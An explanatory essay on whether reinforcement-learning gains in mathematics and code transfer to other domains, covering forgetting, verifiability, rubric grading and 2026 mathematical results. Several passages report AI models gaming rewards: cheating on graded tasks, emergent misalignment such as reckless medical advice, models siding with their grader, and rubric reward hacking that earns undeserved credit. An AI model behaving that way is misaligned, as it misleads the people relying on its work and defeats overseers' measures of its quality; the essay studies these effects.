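The survey can't show that the training method caused the difference. Seven of the nine imitators started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, so further training could weaken that ability. The other six models all started from base models, which usually follow instructions badly and so have more room to improve. The experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base is better evidence because every copy started from the same model.

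### Forgetting

Training a model on one thing can make it worse at another, which researchers call forgetting. After one model was trained to imitate long mathematics solutions, its score for following instructions fell from 69% to 42%, and its score for distinguishing facts from fabrications fell from 36% to 2%. Random guessing would score far higher than 2%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have been able to tell fact from fabrication.

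The trained models' word choices suggest what went wrong. Huan and colleagues checked how highly the original model would have ranked each word a trained model wrote. In a resignation email, the copy trained by reinforcement learning departed from the original model's highly ranked choices at 14 words or word fragments. The copy trained to imitate long solutions did so at 158, many of them words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". It had learned to write as if it were working through a mathematics problem, even in an email.

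They also measured how far each copy's internal activity had moved from the original's. It moved less after reinforcement learning in every group of tests, and they conclude that this stability protects the model's general abilities. The numbers support this only in part. On the tests that need little reasoning, the shift was almost the same after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after imitating long solutions (38.2). Yet the copy trained with reinforcement learning gained 8 points and the other lost 25, so the size of the shift can't explain the difference.

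Another possible cause is the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of examples changes the model. Huan and colleagues used a rate 50 times as high for imitation as for reinforcement learning. Such a gap is common because the two methods work best at different rates, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the forgetting comes from imitation itself.

The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026 gives a more precise explanation, which is that transfer depends on whether the training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own attempts instead of from someone else's text. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy. Supervised fine-tuning can be too, for example if a model writes several solutions and then imitates the correct ones. This version finds that on-policy training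 transfers better whether the model learns from rewards or by imitation. A model's own attempts resemble what it would normally write, so learning from them changes less of its other behaviour.

Studies of model weights also suggest that reinforcement learning makes a fairly contained change. *the path not taken*, a summary of research on this question, describes supervised fine-tuning as changing the principal weights, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes other weights and causes less forgetting. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that keeping only the strongest direction of change in the weights recovered more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. Such a simple change looks more like strengthening an existing ability than storing new knowledge, though the finding doesn't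 prove this.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, also from ICML 2026, proposes that reinforcement learning helps a model combine steps it already knows in new ways, while imitation tends to keep it close to its training examples. If so, reinforcement learning on mathematics should help with other tasks that use the same steps, but do little for tasks that need steps the model never learned.

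### Domains that need their own training

Huan and colleagues trained on only one domain, while Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with answers that a program could check, covering mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 problems from a single domain.

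The models improved at mathematics, code and science when trained in other domains, but improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly when trained on them directly. The results were similar at both model sizes, except that the larger model also improved a little at tables after training in other domains. Such training helped more on easy tests than on hard ones. For example, it helped with simple programming exercises but much less with competition programming.

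*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Models trained on logic reached about 97% on a logic test, while those trained on other domains mostly levelled off at around 30%. On a puzzle test, training on puzzles raised accuracy to about 30%, and training on anything else had little or no effect.

Both studies suggest this is because pretraining included plenty of mathematics, code and science but few logic puzzles. Reinforcement learning could then draw out what the model already knew about mathematics, whatever the training problems were about, but would have to teach it logic puzzles almost from scratch. Neither study tested this by changing the pretraining data. Difficulty is another possible explanation, since Cheng and colleagues found the least transfer on tests where the model began with the lowest scores.

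How easily these models improve at mathematics is some evidence for the explanation. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which Qwen models got much better at mathematics even when researchers gave rewards at random, though the effect was much weaker in other families of models. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on mathematics with training on ordinary chat requests, using a second model to score the chat answers. Training on chat improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and each training run took less than 30 hours of computing on a single graphics processor.

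These results make gains in mathematics a poor test of transfer. If almost any training improves a model's mathematics, an improvement after training on another subject is weak evidence that the subject taught the model anything mathematical.

Cheng and colleagues tried to test whether training teaches a model new skills or draws out ones it already has by giving models many attempts at each problem. If training only makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, the untrained model should catch up when given enough tries. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up at 64 tries on a hard mathematics competition, but it never caught up on zebra puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house from a list of clues. However, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model didn't catch up in mathematics either, and the results changed with the settings for generating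 answers, so the test doesn't cleanly separate teaching new skills from drawing out existing ones.

The gap between specialised and broadly trained models was also most striking on zebra puzzles. Other researchers had trained four models mainly on mathematics, starting from the same Qwen2.5 base models. These scored between 81% and 90% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems for school students, but none scored above 1.2% on zebra puzzles. The models that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains scored 39% and 45% on the puzzles. Answer format may again explain part of this gap. The puzzles give partial credit, so even a random answer should earn something, and scores near zero suggest that the mathematics models often failed to produce a readable answer.

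Training on six domains did little to improve scores on tests outside them. Cheng and colleagues set aside two tests as unseen. On the first, which measures how well a model follows instructions, the broadly trained 32-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% and SimpleRL-32B, one of the models trained on mathematics, scored 55.3%. The broadly trained model led by 34% to 28% on the second, but that test includes reasoning and data analysis, which resemble domains it had trained on.

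Reinforcement learning can also cause losses in other domains. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of the smaller model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard ones. The copy trained on hard problems did better at mathematics, including scoring 6 points higher on the competition test. But it scored 73% on simple programming exercises, compared with 82% for the other copy, and its programming score collapsed partway through training. Developers who want the best mathematics model may therefore choose training problems that make it worse at something else.

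### Training on neighbouring tasks

Transfer is often larger between similar tasks. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples, cases that disprove a mathematical claim. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65%, although the training included no problems from that test. The paper attributes the transfer to the reinforcement learning stage, but imitation training had already raised the MATH-500 score to 55%. The starting score also looks low, since the larger Qwen3-14B-Base scored 60% on the same problems in Huan and colleagues' tests. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to complete its answers.

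The experiment closest to commercial practice used Kimi K2.7 Code, a much larger open model for programming from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training it by reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks in which a model works through many steps on its own. After training, the model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. Four of these benchmarks came out after the researchers had collected the training tasks, so the training data can't have included them. The largest gain is among the least certain, because it comes from a set of only 20 software projects that take hours to build. The model completed one before training and five after, which could be luck.

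The paper concludes that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and that the training taught it how to finish tasks. A model that learns to see a long task through might get better at work far removed from programming, such as organising a conference, as well as at repairing software. But the benchmarks resemble the training tasks too closely to show whether this happens.

The table below sets some of these results side by side. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, and the changes are in percentage points.

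| Training | Starting model | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, by RL | Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics (average of four tests) | +26 |
| Mathematics, by RL | Qwen3-14B-Base | Science questions | +15 |
| Mathematics, by RL | Qwen3-14B-Base | Programming | +11 |
| Mathematics, by RL | Qwen3-14B-Base | Medical exam questions | +3 |
| Mathematics, by RL | Qwen3-14B-Base | Following instructions | +1 |
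| Mathematics, by imitating long solutions | Qwen3-14B-Base | Programming | −8 |
| Mathematics, by imitating long solutions | Qwen3-14B-Base | Following instructions | −27 |
| Counterexamples, by imitation and then RL | Qwen3-4B | School competition mathematics | +52 |
| Multi-step coding tasks, by RL | Kimi K2.7 Code | Six outside benchmarks | +5 to +20 |

### Code in pretraining

All of these experiments add training to a model that has already finished pretraining. An older question is whether including code in pretraining helps with tasks unrelated to code. In 2022, some researchers guessed that training on code explained why OpenAI's newer models were better than the original GPT-3 at reasoning step by step. OpenAI had also changed several other things, so nobody outside the company could check.

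Controlled experiments followed in 2024, on models that are very small by today's standards. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and world knowledge by up to 4.2%, relative to text-only models. Performance on code rose twelvefold, though from a very low starting point.

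Jackson Petty and colleagues reported a more mixed result the same year, in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* More code helped with mathematics and with tasks that need structured answers, but it could harm performance on tests of grammar and world knowledge. When the total amount of training data is fixed, adding code means removing other data. The effect sizes are out of date, but the results show that transfer from code can occur in pretraining and that adding code can worsen performance on other tasks.

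### Behaviour can spread further than skill

Narrow training sometimes changes how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that the model suggested a bored user try taking expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In a related experiment, training a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds made it express nineteenth-century opinions about women.

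This spread has limits. The model could learn to write insecure code without becoming worse in other ways when the user explained that the code was for a cybersecurity class. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed practice tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model readily cheated on other graded tasks, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers presented the request as a graded task.

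Good behaviour can also transfer from one domain to another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness to its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests of honesty, safety and health advice. Training on health conversations alone improved results on tests unrelated to health.

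None of this shows that skills transfer as widely. A model that starts giving reckless medical advice hasn't learned any medicine. It could already give that advice, and the training made it more likely to. But the strict tributary model would be wrong about behaviour, because training in one domain clearly can change what a model does in distant ones. Useful habits, such as checking its work, might spread in the same way.

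### Why some habits spread

Researchers have begun to describe this process mathematically. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If the traits of individual attempts stay fixed and training only changes how common each kind of attempt is, the equation reduces to

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average of *w*

Here *z* is how strongly an attempt shows some trait, *w* is how much weight training gives that attempt, and Cov is the covariance between them.

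Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at mathematics problems and gets 50 right. It checks its work in 40 attempts, 30 of which are correct. If the weight *w* is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the covariance between *w* and checking is 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.10. Dividing by the average weight of 0.5 gives 0.20, so checking should rise from 40% of attempts to 60%, though real training moves only part of the way at each step. The calculation would be the same for a habit that accompanied correct answers without helping to produce them, such as numbering each line, which is why the paper calls such traits hitchhikers.

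To test the equation, the researchers trained a model on grade-school mathematics and tracked features of its internal activity. The direction in which a feature moved was associated with whether it had initially correlated positively or negatively with reward, but features differed in how far they moved. The experiment didn't measure whether the same features changed outside mathematics.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

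Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 practice attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn a reward on all 10,000, just as a general strategy can. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn a reward on only 100 attempts, while a general strategy can still earn one on all 10,000.

Whether this is good depends on the strategy. Persistence and careful checking work in many environments, but so does working out what the grader rewards and producing it. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, proposes that varied training makes such reward-seeking more likely. In its simplified mathematical model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough.

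If van der Weij and colleagues are right, experiments that train a model on one domain may underestimate the transfer that varied training produces. Training only on mathematics rewards a strategy specific to mathematics about as much as a general one. The models that Cheng and colleagues trained on six domains are a partial test, and they improved little at following instructions. But the leading companies train on far more than six domains.

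### From small models to frontier models

The most capable models differ in size and training from the models in most of these experiments. Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the leading companies as betting that training on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of varied environments will teach general skills, such as making progress for weeks on a task with no clear instructions. No published experiment has tested this by leaving a domain out of the training and measuring how performance in that domain changes.

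A finding about one model's training may not hold for another. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in its reinforcement learning sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, a fully documented open model, and didn't find the effect. The difference could come from the models' size, their training or the details of the experiment.

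Training after pretraining can greatly raise a model's general score, according to the companies' own figures. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, describes a comparison by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text, which is what pretraining teaches, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and o1 scored 142.5. The later o3 scored 149, again with almost no change in text prediction. Kaplan attributes the gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, which he says raises ability without improving text prediction.

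This shows that better pretraining isn't the only way to raise a broad set of scores, but it doesn't measure transfer. OpenAI may have trained o1 and o3 on many of the domains the index covers, and the index leans toward mathematics and reasoning, where even small models gain easily.

Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which supplies data and practice environments to several large developers, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that some generalisation happens but that there are "fundamental limitations". Rane expects companies' models to diverge as each company chooses which activities to train. Scale AI has an interest in this view, because it would sell fewer environments if training in one carried over freely to the others.

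The ratio of about a third for reasoning tests shouldn't go into a forecast about frontier models. It comes from one 14-billion-parameter model, one training domain and three tests, all in subjects that pretraining probably covered well. Larger models and more varied training might raise it. It might be lower for work unlike anything in the pretraining data, as it was for logic puzzles.

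## Why did mathematics and code advance first?

Gains transfer only partly between domains, so AI's progress in a domain depends heavily on how much developers can train models in it directly. They can do a great deal of training in mathematics and code because a computer can check the work in seconds. Most other work can't be checked this way. But AI companies have also put more effort into mathematics and code than into most other work. If other domains lag because of neglect, the gap should be easier to close than if they lag because of the nature of the work.

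### How a check becomes learning

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. The model went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), without imitating worked solutions in between. It wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program scored them by fixed rules. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that the program could compare it with the answer key. For programming contest problems, the program compiled the model's code and ran it on test cases.

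The training method then turns these scores into weights. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and gets two right. Each correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The weight *A* on an attempt with reward *r* is

*A* = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation

A correct attempt therefore gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The weights set how strongly training reinforces or discourages each attempt. The two correct attempts together count as much as the six wrong ones. A lucky guess gets the same weight as a careful solution because the program checks only the final answer.

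R1-Zero went through 10,400 training rounds, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on a school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all eight succeed. When each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the probability that *N* attempts include both successes and failures is

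1 − *p*ᴺ − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

as Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, point out. For eight attempts, this gives the following.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that the model learns from the question |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 8% |

Even when a model succeeds on a very hard question, it learns from only the one or two attempts that happened to work. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes this signal as sparse and noisy.

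### What a domain needs

These mechanics imply four requirements. The most obvious is an automatic way to check each attempt. People grading R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts at five minutes each would have needed more than 200 working years.

Attempts also have to take little compute to make and little time to check. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the tests took too long. The finished R1 model reached the 96th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, but Guo and colleagues reported no huge improvement over its predecessor at software engineering. Both tasks are programming, so subject matter can't explain the difference in results.

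A third requirement is a large supply of tasks at the right difficulty, because the model learns little from questions it nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. As it improves, developers need harder tasks. Mathematics already has problems ranging from primary school level to the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Finally, pretraining must have covered the domain well enough for the model to succeed occasionally when RLVR begins, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. It is unclear whether RLVR can teach new skills or mainly draws out existing ones.

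Training can also make a model less likely to use unusual solutions. Suppose half of all attempts at a question succeed, and one attempt in twenty succeeds by an uncommon method. With eight attempts, there is a 66% chance that the model learns something from the question without having tried the uncommon method. When that happens, other methods become more likely and the uncommon one less likely. In one of Plyusov and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained with eight attempts per question instead of two did better on a single try but was less likely to find at least one correct answer in 256 tries.

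In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives a similar list. People should agree on what a good solution is, and a check should be fast, easy to run on many solutions at once, closely related to real quality, and able to rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Wei proposes as a law that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Developers can make a task more verifiable by preparing the means of checking it in advance. A contest problem becomes easy to check once somebody has written the answer key, and a program once somebody has written good tests.

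Rough ratings for five domains look like this.

| | Automatic check | Cheap attempts | Tasks at the right difficulty | Coverage in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Good, where tests exist | Good for small programs, worse for large ones | Good | Very good |
| Formal proof | Excellent | Good | Good | Mixed: much ordinary mathematics, little formal proof |
| Essay writing | Poor | Good | Good | Very good |
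| Medicine | Good for exam questions, poor for treating patients | Good for exam questions, poor for treating patients | Mixed | Mixed: many textbooks, few patient records |
| Laboratory biology | Mixed: experiments give answers, but noisy ones | Poor: days or weeks each | Poor | Mixed: many papers, little on hands-on technique |

Essay writing lacks only an automatic check. Models can easily generate more essays, and pretraining includes millions of them, but no program can identify the better of two essays the way a test suite can identify which of two programs works. Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it.

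Formal proof has nearly the opposite profile, with very little human-written material but an excellent check. The 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof probably exceed everything humans had written in the same language, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The check can probably make up for some of this shortage, because every proof that passes can become new training material.

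### Searching with many agents

A good check is also useful after training, when people use a model to search for the answer to a single hard problem. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success, and 50,000 have more than a 99% chance.

But somebody has to find the successful attempt. If exactly one of the 10,000 attempts is right and the check wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones, about 100 wrong answers will pass along with the right one. Running more attempts increases both in proportion, so people have more wrong answers to sort through. If the check never accepted a wrong answer, extra computing power would lead to progress without that added work.

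Proof checkers come very close to this ideal. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that in Lean, the most popular one, a small section of code called the kernel checks every step of a proof against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

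Checking each step also stops small errors from accumulating. If a model gets 99.9% of steps right, a proof of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of having no errors. With a proof checker, the model can find each bad step and try it again. Different agents can work on different parts of the proof, and each can rely on any part that has passed the checker without trusting the agent that wrote it. Programmers get a weaker version of this benefit by testing each part of a large program separately.

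Discrete mathematics, which deals with separate objects such as whole numbers and networks, suits AI especially well because a solution is often a finite object that a program can score directly. Wei's example is a geometric puzzle with the same feature, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many candidate solutions and keeps improving the best ones, made progress on it. The method didn't have to work on other problems because the goal was to solve just this one.

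Search can work without a formal check at every step. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents for 88 hours. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that another model then spent 17 hours translating the finished proof into Lean. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* says the agents could message one another and run code during the search. The agents may have learned to judge informal mathematical arguments well through earlier training on checkable problems, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that tests this.

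### The argument from verifiability

Andrej Karpathy thinks this mechanism explains much of AI's jaggedness. In an essay that Willison (2025) quotes, he argues that AI can learn a task well if it can practise it. The model must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) writes that language models automate what people can verify, whereas traditional software automates what people can specify.

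Karpathy's best evidence comes from within programming. AI-written code usually works, but he complains that it is often bloated, repetitive and brittle. He repeatedly asked models to simplify a small program for training a language model, and they couldn't. Training rewards code that passes tests, and Karpathy suspects that AI developers reward elegant code poorly or not at all. If models' coding skill came from general ability alone, a model that can restructure 100,000 lines of code ought to be able to simplify a small program.

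However, the broader evidence has a selection effect. Like the tests behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly all popular benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, and Wei observes that benchmarks without such answers would struggle to become popular. Models might have improved a good deal at giving advice or writing speeches without any benchmark recording it.

Karpathy also changed his argument in 2026 to include how much developers care about a domain. OpenAI's models became much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Karpathy attributes this to somebody at OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data to pretraining, though some people took it as a sign of greater general intelligence. Chess was just as verifiable before the improvement, so verifiability can't explain its timing.

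In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng describes the work behind such improvements. To teach a model about a niche in finance or health care, researchers may have to find or generate data, remove duplicates and low-quality text, and paraphrase what remains. To teach it to use a web browser, they may have to build many simulated websites where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. Ng argues that people generalise to a much wider range of tasks from far less text and practice. He still expects rapid progress, partly from this piecemeal work and partly from models' limited ability to generalise.

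### When the check takes decades

In *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview with the mathematician, Patel uses the history of astronomy to argue that confirming a correct scientific idea can take decades or even millennia. Aristarchus proposed in antiquity that the planets go around the Sun, and Copernicus revived the idea in the sixteenth century. But Copernicus assumed that the orbits were circles, and his predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's older system, which put the Earth at the centre.

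A misleading reward is a worse problem than a slow one. A training program that scored theories by the accuracy of their predictions would have rewarded Ptolemy's theory and penalized Copernicus's. Copernicus's better theory survived because astronomers judged it on other grounds, and Patel doubts anyone could yet write those grounds down as a reward.

Tao also argues that generating ideas without an equal amount of verification produces "slop". Johannes Kepler first believed that the five regular solids, such as the cube, determined the spacing of the planets. Tycho Brahe's observations, which took decades and were ten times as precise as any before them, showed that this beautiful theory was off by about 10%. Kepler eventually used the same data to work out that the orbits are ellipses.

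Once Brahe's data existed, testing another formula was relatively quick. Patel suggests that a language model could do this part of Kepler's work, trying odd relationships for years until one fits. AI could therefore speed up science a great deal where good data already exist, but in other areas somebody still has to collect them. The Korea Times gives cancer research as an example, because living systems take years to respond to an experiment.

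### Separate systems for weather and proteins

Some of the best-known advances in AI come from systems that aren't language models. Kerry and Mishra (2025), in *The myth of the monolith*, note that Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins and GraphCast to forecast the weather, separately from its Gemini language models. Most systems for driving cars and reading medical scans were also specialised when they wrote.

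AlphaFold and GraphCast learned from a large supply of correct answers instead of by trial and error. AlphaFold had more than 100,000 protein structures, which biologists had worked out through half a century of slow experiments, and GraphCast had about four decades of weather records.

AlphaFold and GraphCast show that AI can excel outside mathematics and code when it has enough data. But improving GraphCast does not change Gemini, so it is not evidence that language models are becoming more generally capable. Similarly, a theorem, a protein structure and a hurricane forecast produced by different systems are not signs of one rising intelligence.

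The division between general and specialised systems may not last. Kerry and Mishra also report surveys in which companies increasingly used general-purpose AI for jobs that specialised systems once did, such as medical imaging and fraud detection. A language model can also use a specialised system as a tool, and the combination improves whenever either part does.

### Rewards without an exact check

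The main reply to the verifiability argument is that developers can build checks for other domains. Karpathy himself says that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggests that a panel of language models could judge writing.

An older way to do this is to train a grader on preferences. DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers, used a language model to judge which answer in each pair was better, and trained a grader to predict those judgements. It used this grader for only the last 400 of the 1,700 rounds in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer training with the grader could teach the model to exploit it. During that stage, which also included more training on reasoning, R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges ordinary chat answers, rose from 62% to 88%. DeepSeek used no learned graders for mathematics and code.

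By August 2026, grading by rubric had become a standard method for tasks without checkable answers, according to *Rubric Dropout* (2026). A rubric lists weighted criteria for a particular question. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for using plain language. An answer that does everything except ask about symptoms earns 7 out of 10 points, a reward of 0.7.

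Rubrics give more information than a single verdict. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) uses them to train models to give feedback on student essays, where a right-or-wrong reward would be too coarse. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes an experiment in which combining rubrics with exact checks did better than either alone.

The difficulty is that the judge makes mistakes, and training finds them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as

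score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias in a judge's scores does not average out over many attempts, as noise tends to. Suppose a judge gives 2 extra points to any answer that includes a confident claim to be complete. An answer worth 6 with this claim scores 8 and beats an answer worth 7 without it, so training favours the worse answer. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without a matching improvement in what it was supposed to measure.

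In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge or a strong one. Every 25 rounds, they counted the criteria that the judge had newly credited but three leading models all rejected.

| | Undeserved share of new credit, weak judge | Undeserved share of new credit, strong judge |
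|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the model was mostly learning to earn credit it didn't deserve. The judge often accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, or gave credit for points they never stated. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

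The rubrics were still flawed even with a better judge. After the medical training with the strong judge, the three leading models chose the trained model's answers over the original model's on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

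Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include. It is easy to list facts that belong in an answer, but much harder to list every way it could be misleading. This explanation fits the results, though they didn't test it by training on different rubrics. They also ran each setting only once and had models, not doctors, judge the final answers.

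Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* ignores a random selection of the criteria in each round, so that the model can't keep aiming at the same ones, and finds that ignoring 30–50% works best. *MetaRubric* (2026) adjusts the rubric during training and requires explicit checks that an answer contains what a criterion specifies, which gave better results on medical tasks than a fixed rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. These methods reduce the problem, but a judge with a rubric is still much less reliable than a proof checker. The Decoder reported in 2026 that OpenAI had released nothing concrete after rumours the previous summer of a "universal verifier" for every domain.

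Simulated environments solve a different problem, the expense of real-world attempts. A model can practise booking flights on a copy of a travel website thousands of times without buying a ticket, and a program can check whether it booked the right flight. But the model learns to succeed in the simulation, which may differ from the real world. According to The Korea Times, the Wright brothers tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel before their successful flight in 1903. Their rival Samuel Langley also tested small models, but his full-sized aircraft fell into the Potomac River because the design did not scale up.

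### The domain or the effort?

Other domains lag partly because of the nature of the work and partly because of where developers have focused their effort. The balance between these two causes varies with the kind of work.

Much office work seems to lag mainly because training environments for it take effort to build. For the research finances that Helen Toner's colleague manages, for example, a developer could build copies of the web portals, fill them with invented grants and check automatically whether the model charged each expense to the right account. This would be tedious, and the phone calls would be hard to imitate, but nothing about the work makes it impossible. Karpathy told startup founders that the leading companies don't yet use some valuable environments of this kind. He declined to give examples, so it is hard to know how many there are.

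Companies choose to work on code first for commercial as well as technical reasons. Customers pay for coding tools, and the companies' own engineers use them. If another domain lags for lack of effort, AI should improve quickly there once a company invests in it, as it did at chess.

Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation for why writing has lagged. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots to write, so companies have every reason to improve the results. They also have plenty of text and can easily generate many attempts, but they lack a reliable way to tell good writing from writing that pleases a judge. Stronger judges may gradually provide one, since the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment was much harder to exploit than the weak one. Medical advice poses a similar problem, though doctors can eventually compare it with what happens to patients.

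Much of the delay in laboratory biology comes from how long experiments take. A company could buy more robots and run thousands of experiments at once, but cells would still take days to grow and a clinical trial would still take years. Simulations can replace some of this work, but only after researchers have done enough real experiments to know when the simulations are accurate.

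## Have gains in mathematics and code been followed by gains elsewhere?

AI improved in many fields during 2026, including some that have little to do with mathematics or code. Gains in those fields support the single-level view over the tributary model only if nobody was training models for them, and companies rarely disclose what they train on.

### From discrete geometry to the Riemann hypothesis

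The essayist Alberto (2026) recalls that in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged the best AI models able to solve problems of about contest difficulty. By the end of November, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Branch | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20 | Unit-distance conjecture disproved | Discrete geometry | Unreleased OpenAI model |
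| July 10 | Cycle Double Cover conjecture proved | Graph theory | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra |
| July 20 | Jacobian conjecture disproved | Algebraic geometry | Claude Fable |
| August 1 | Ten results | Group theory, coding theory, quantum complexity and others | Early version of GPT-6 Astra |
| September 8 | Navier–Stokes problem solved | Differential equations | Newer unreleased OpenAI model |
| October 6 | 372 results | Most branches | The same newer model |
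| November 20 | Riemann hypothesis proved | Number theory | Unreleased version of Claude, with a mathematician |

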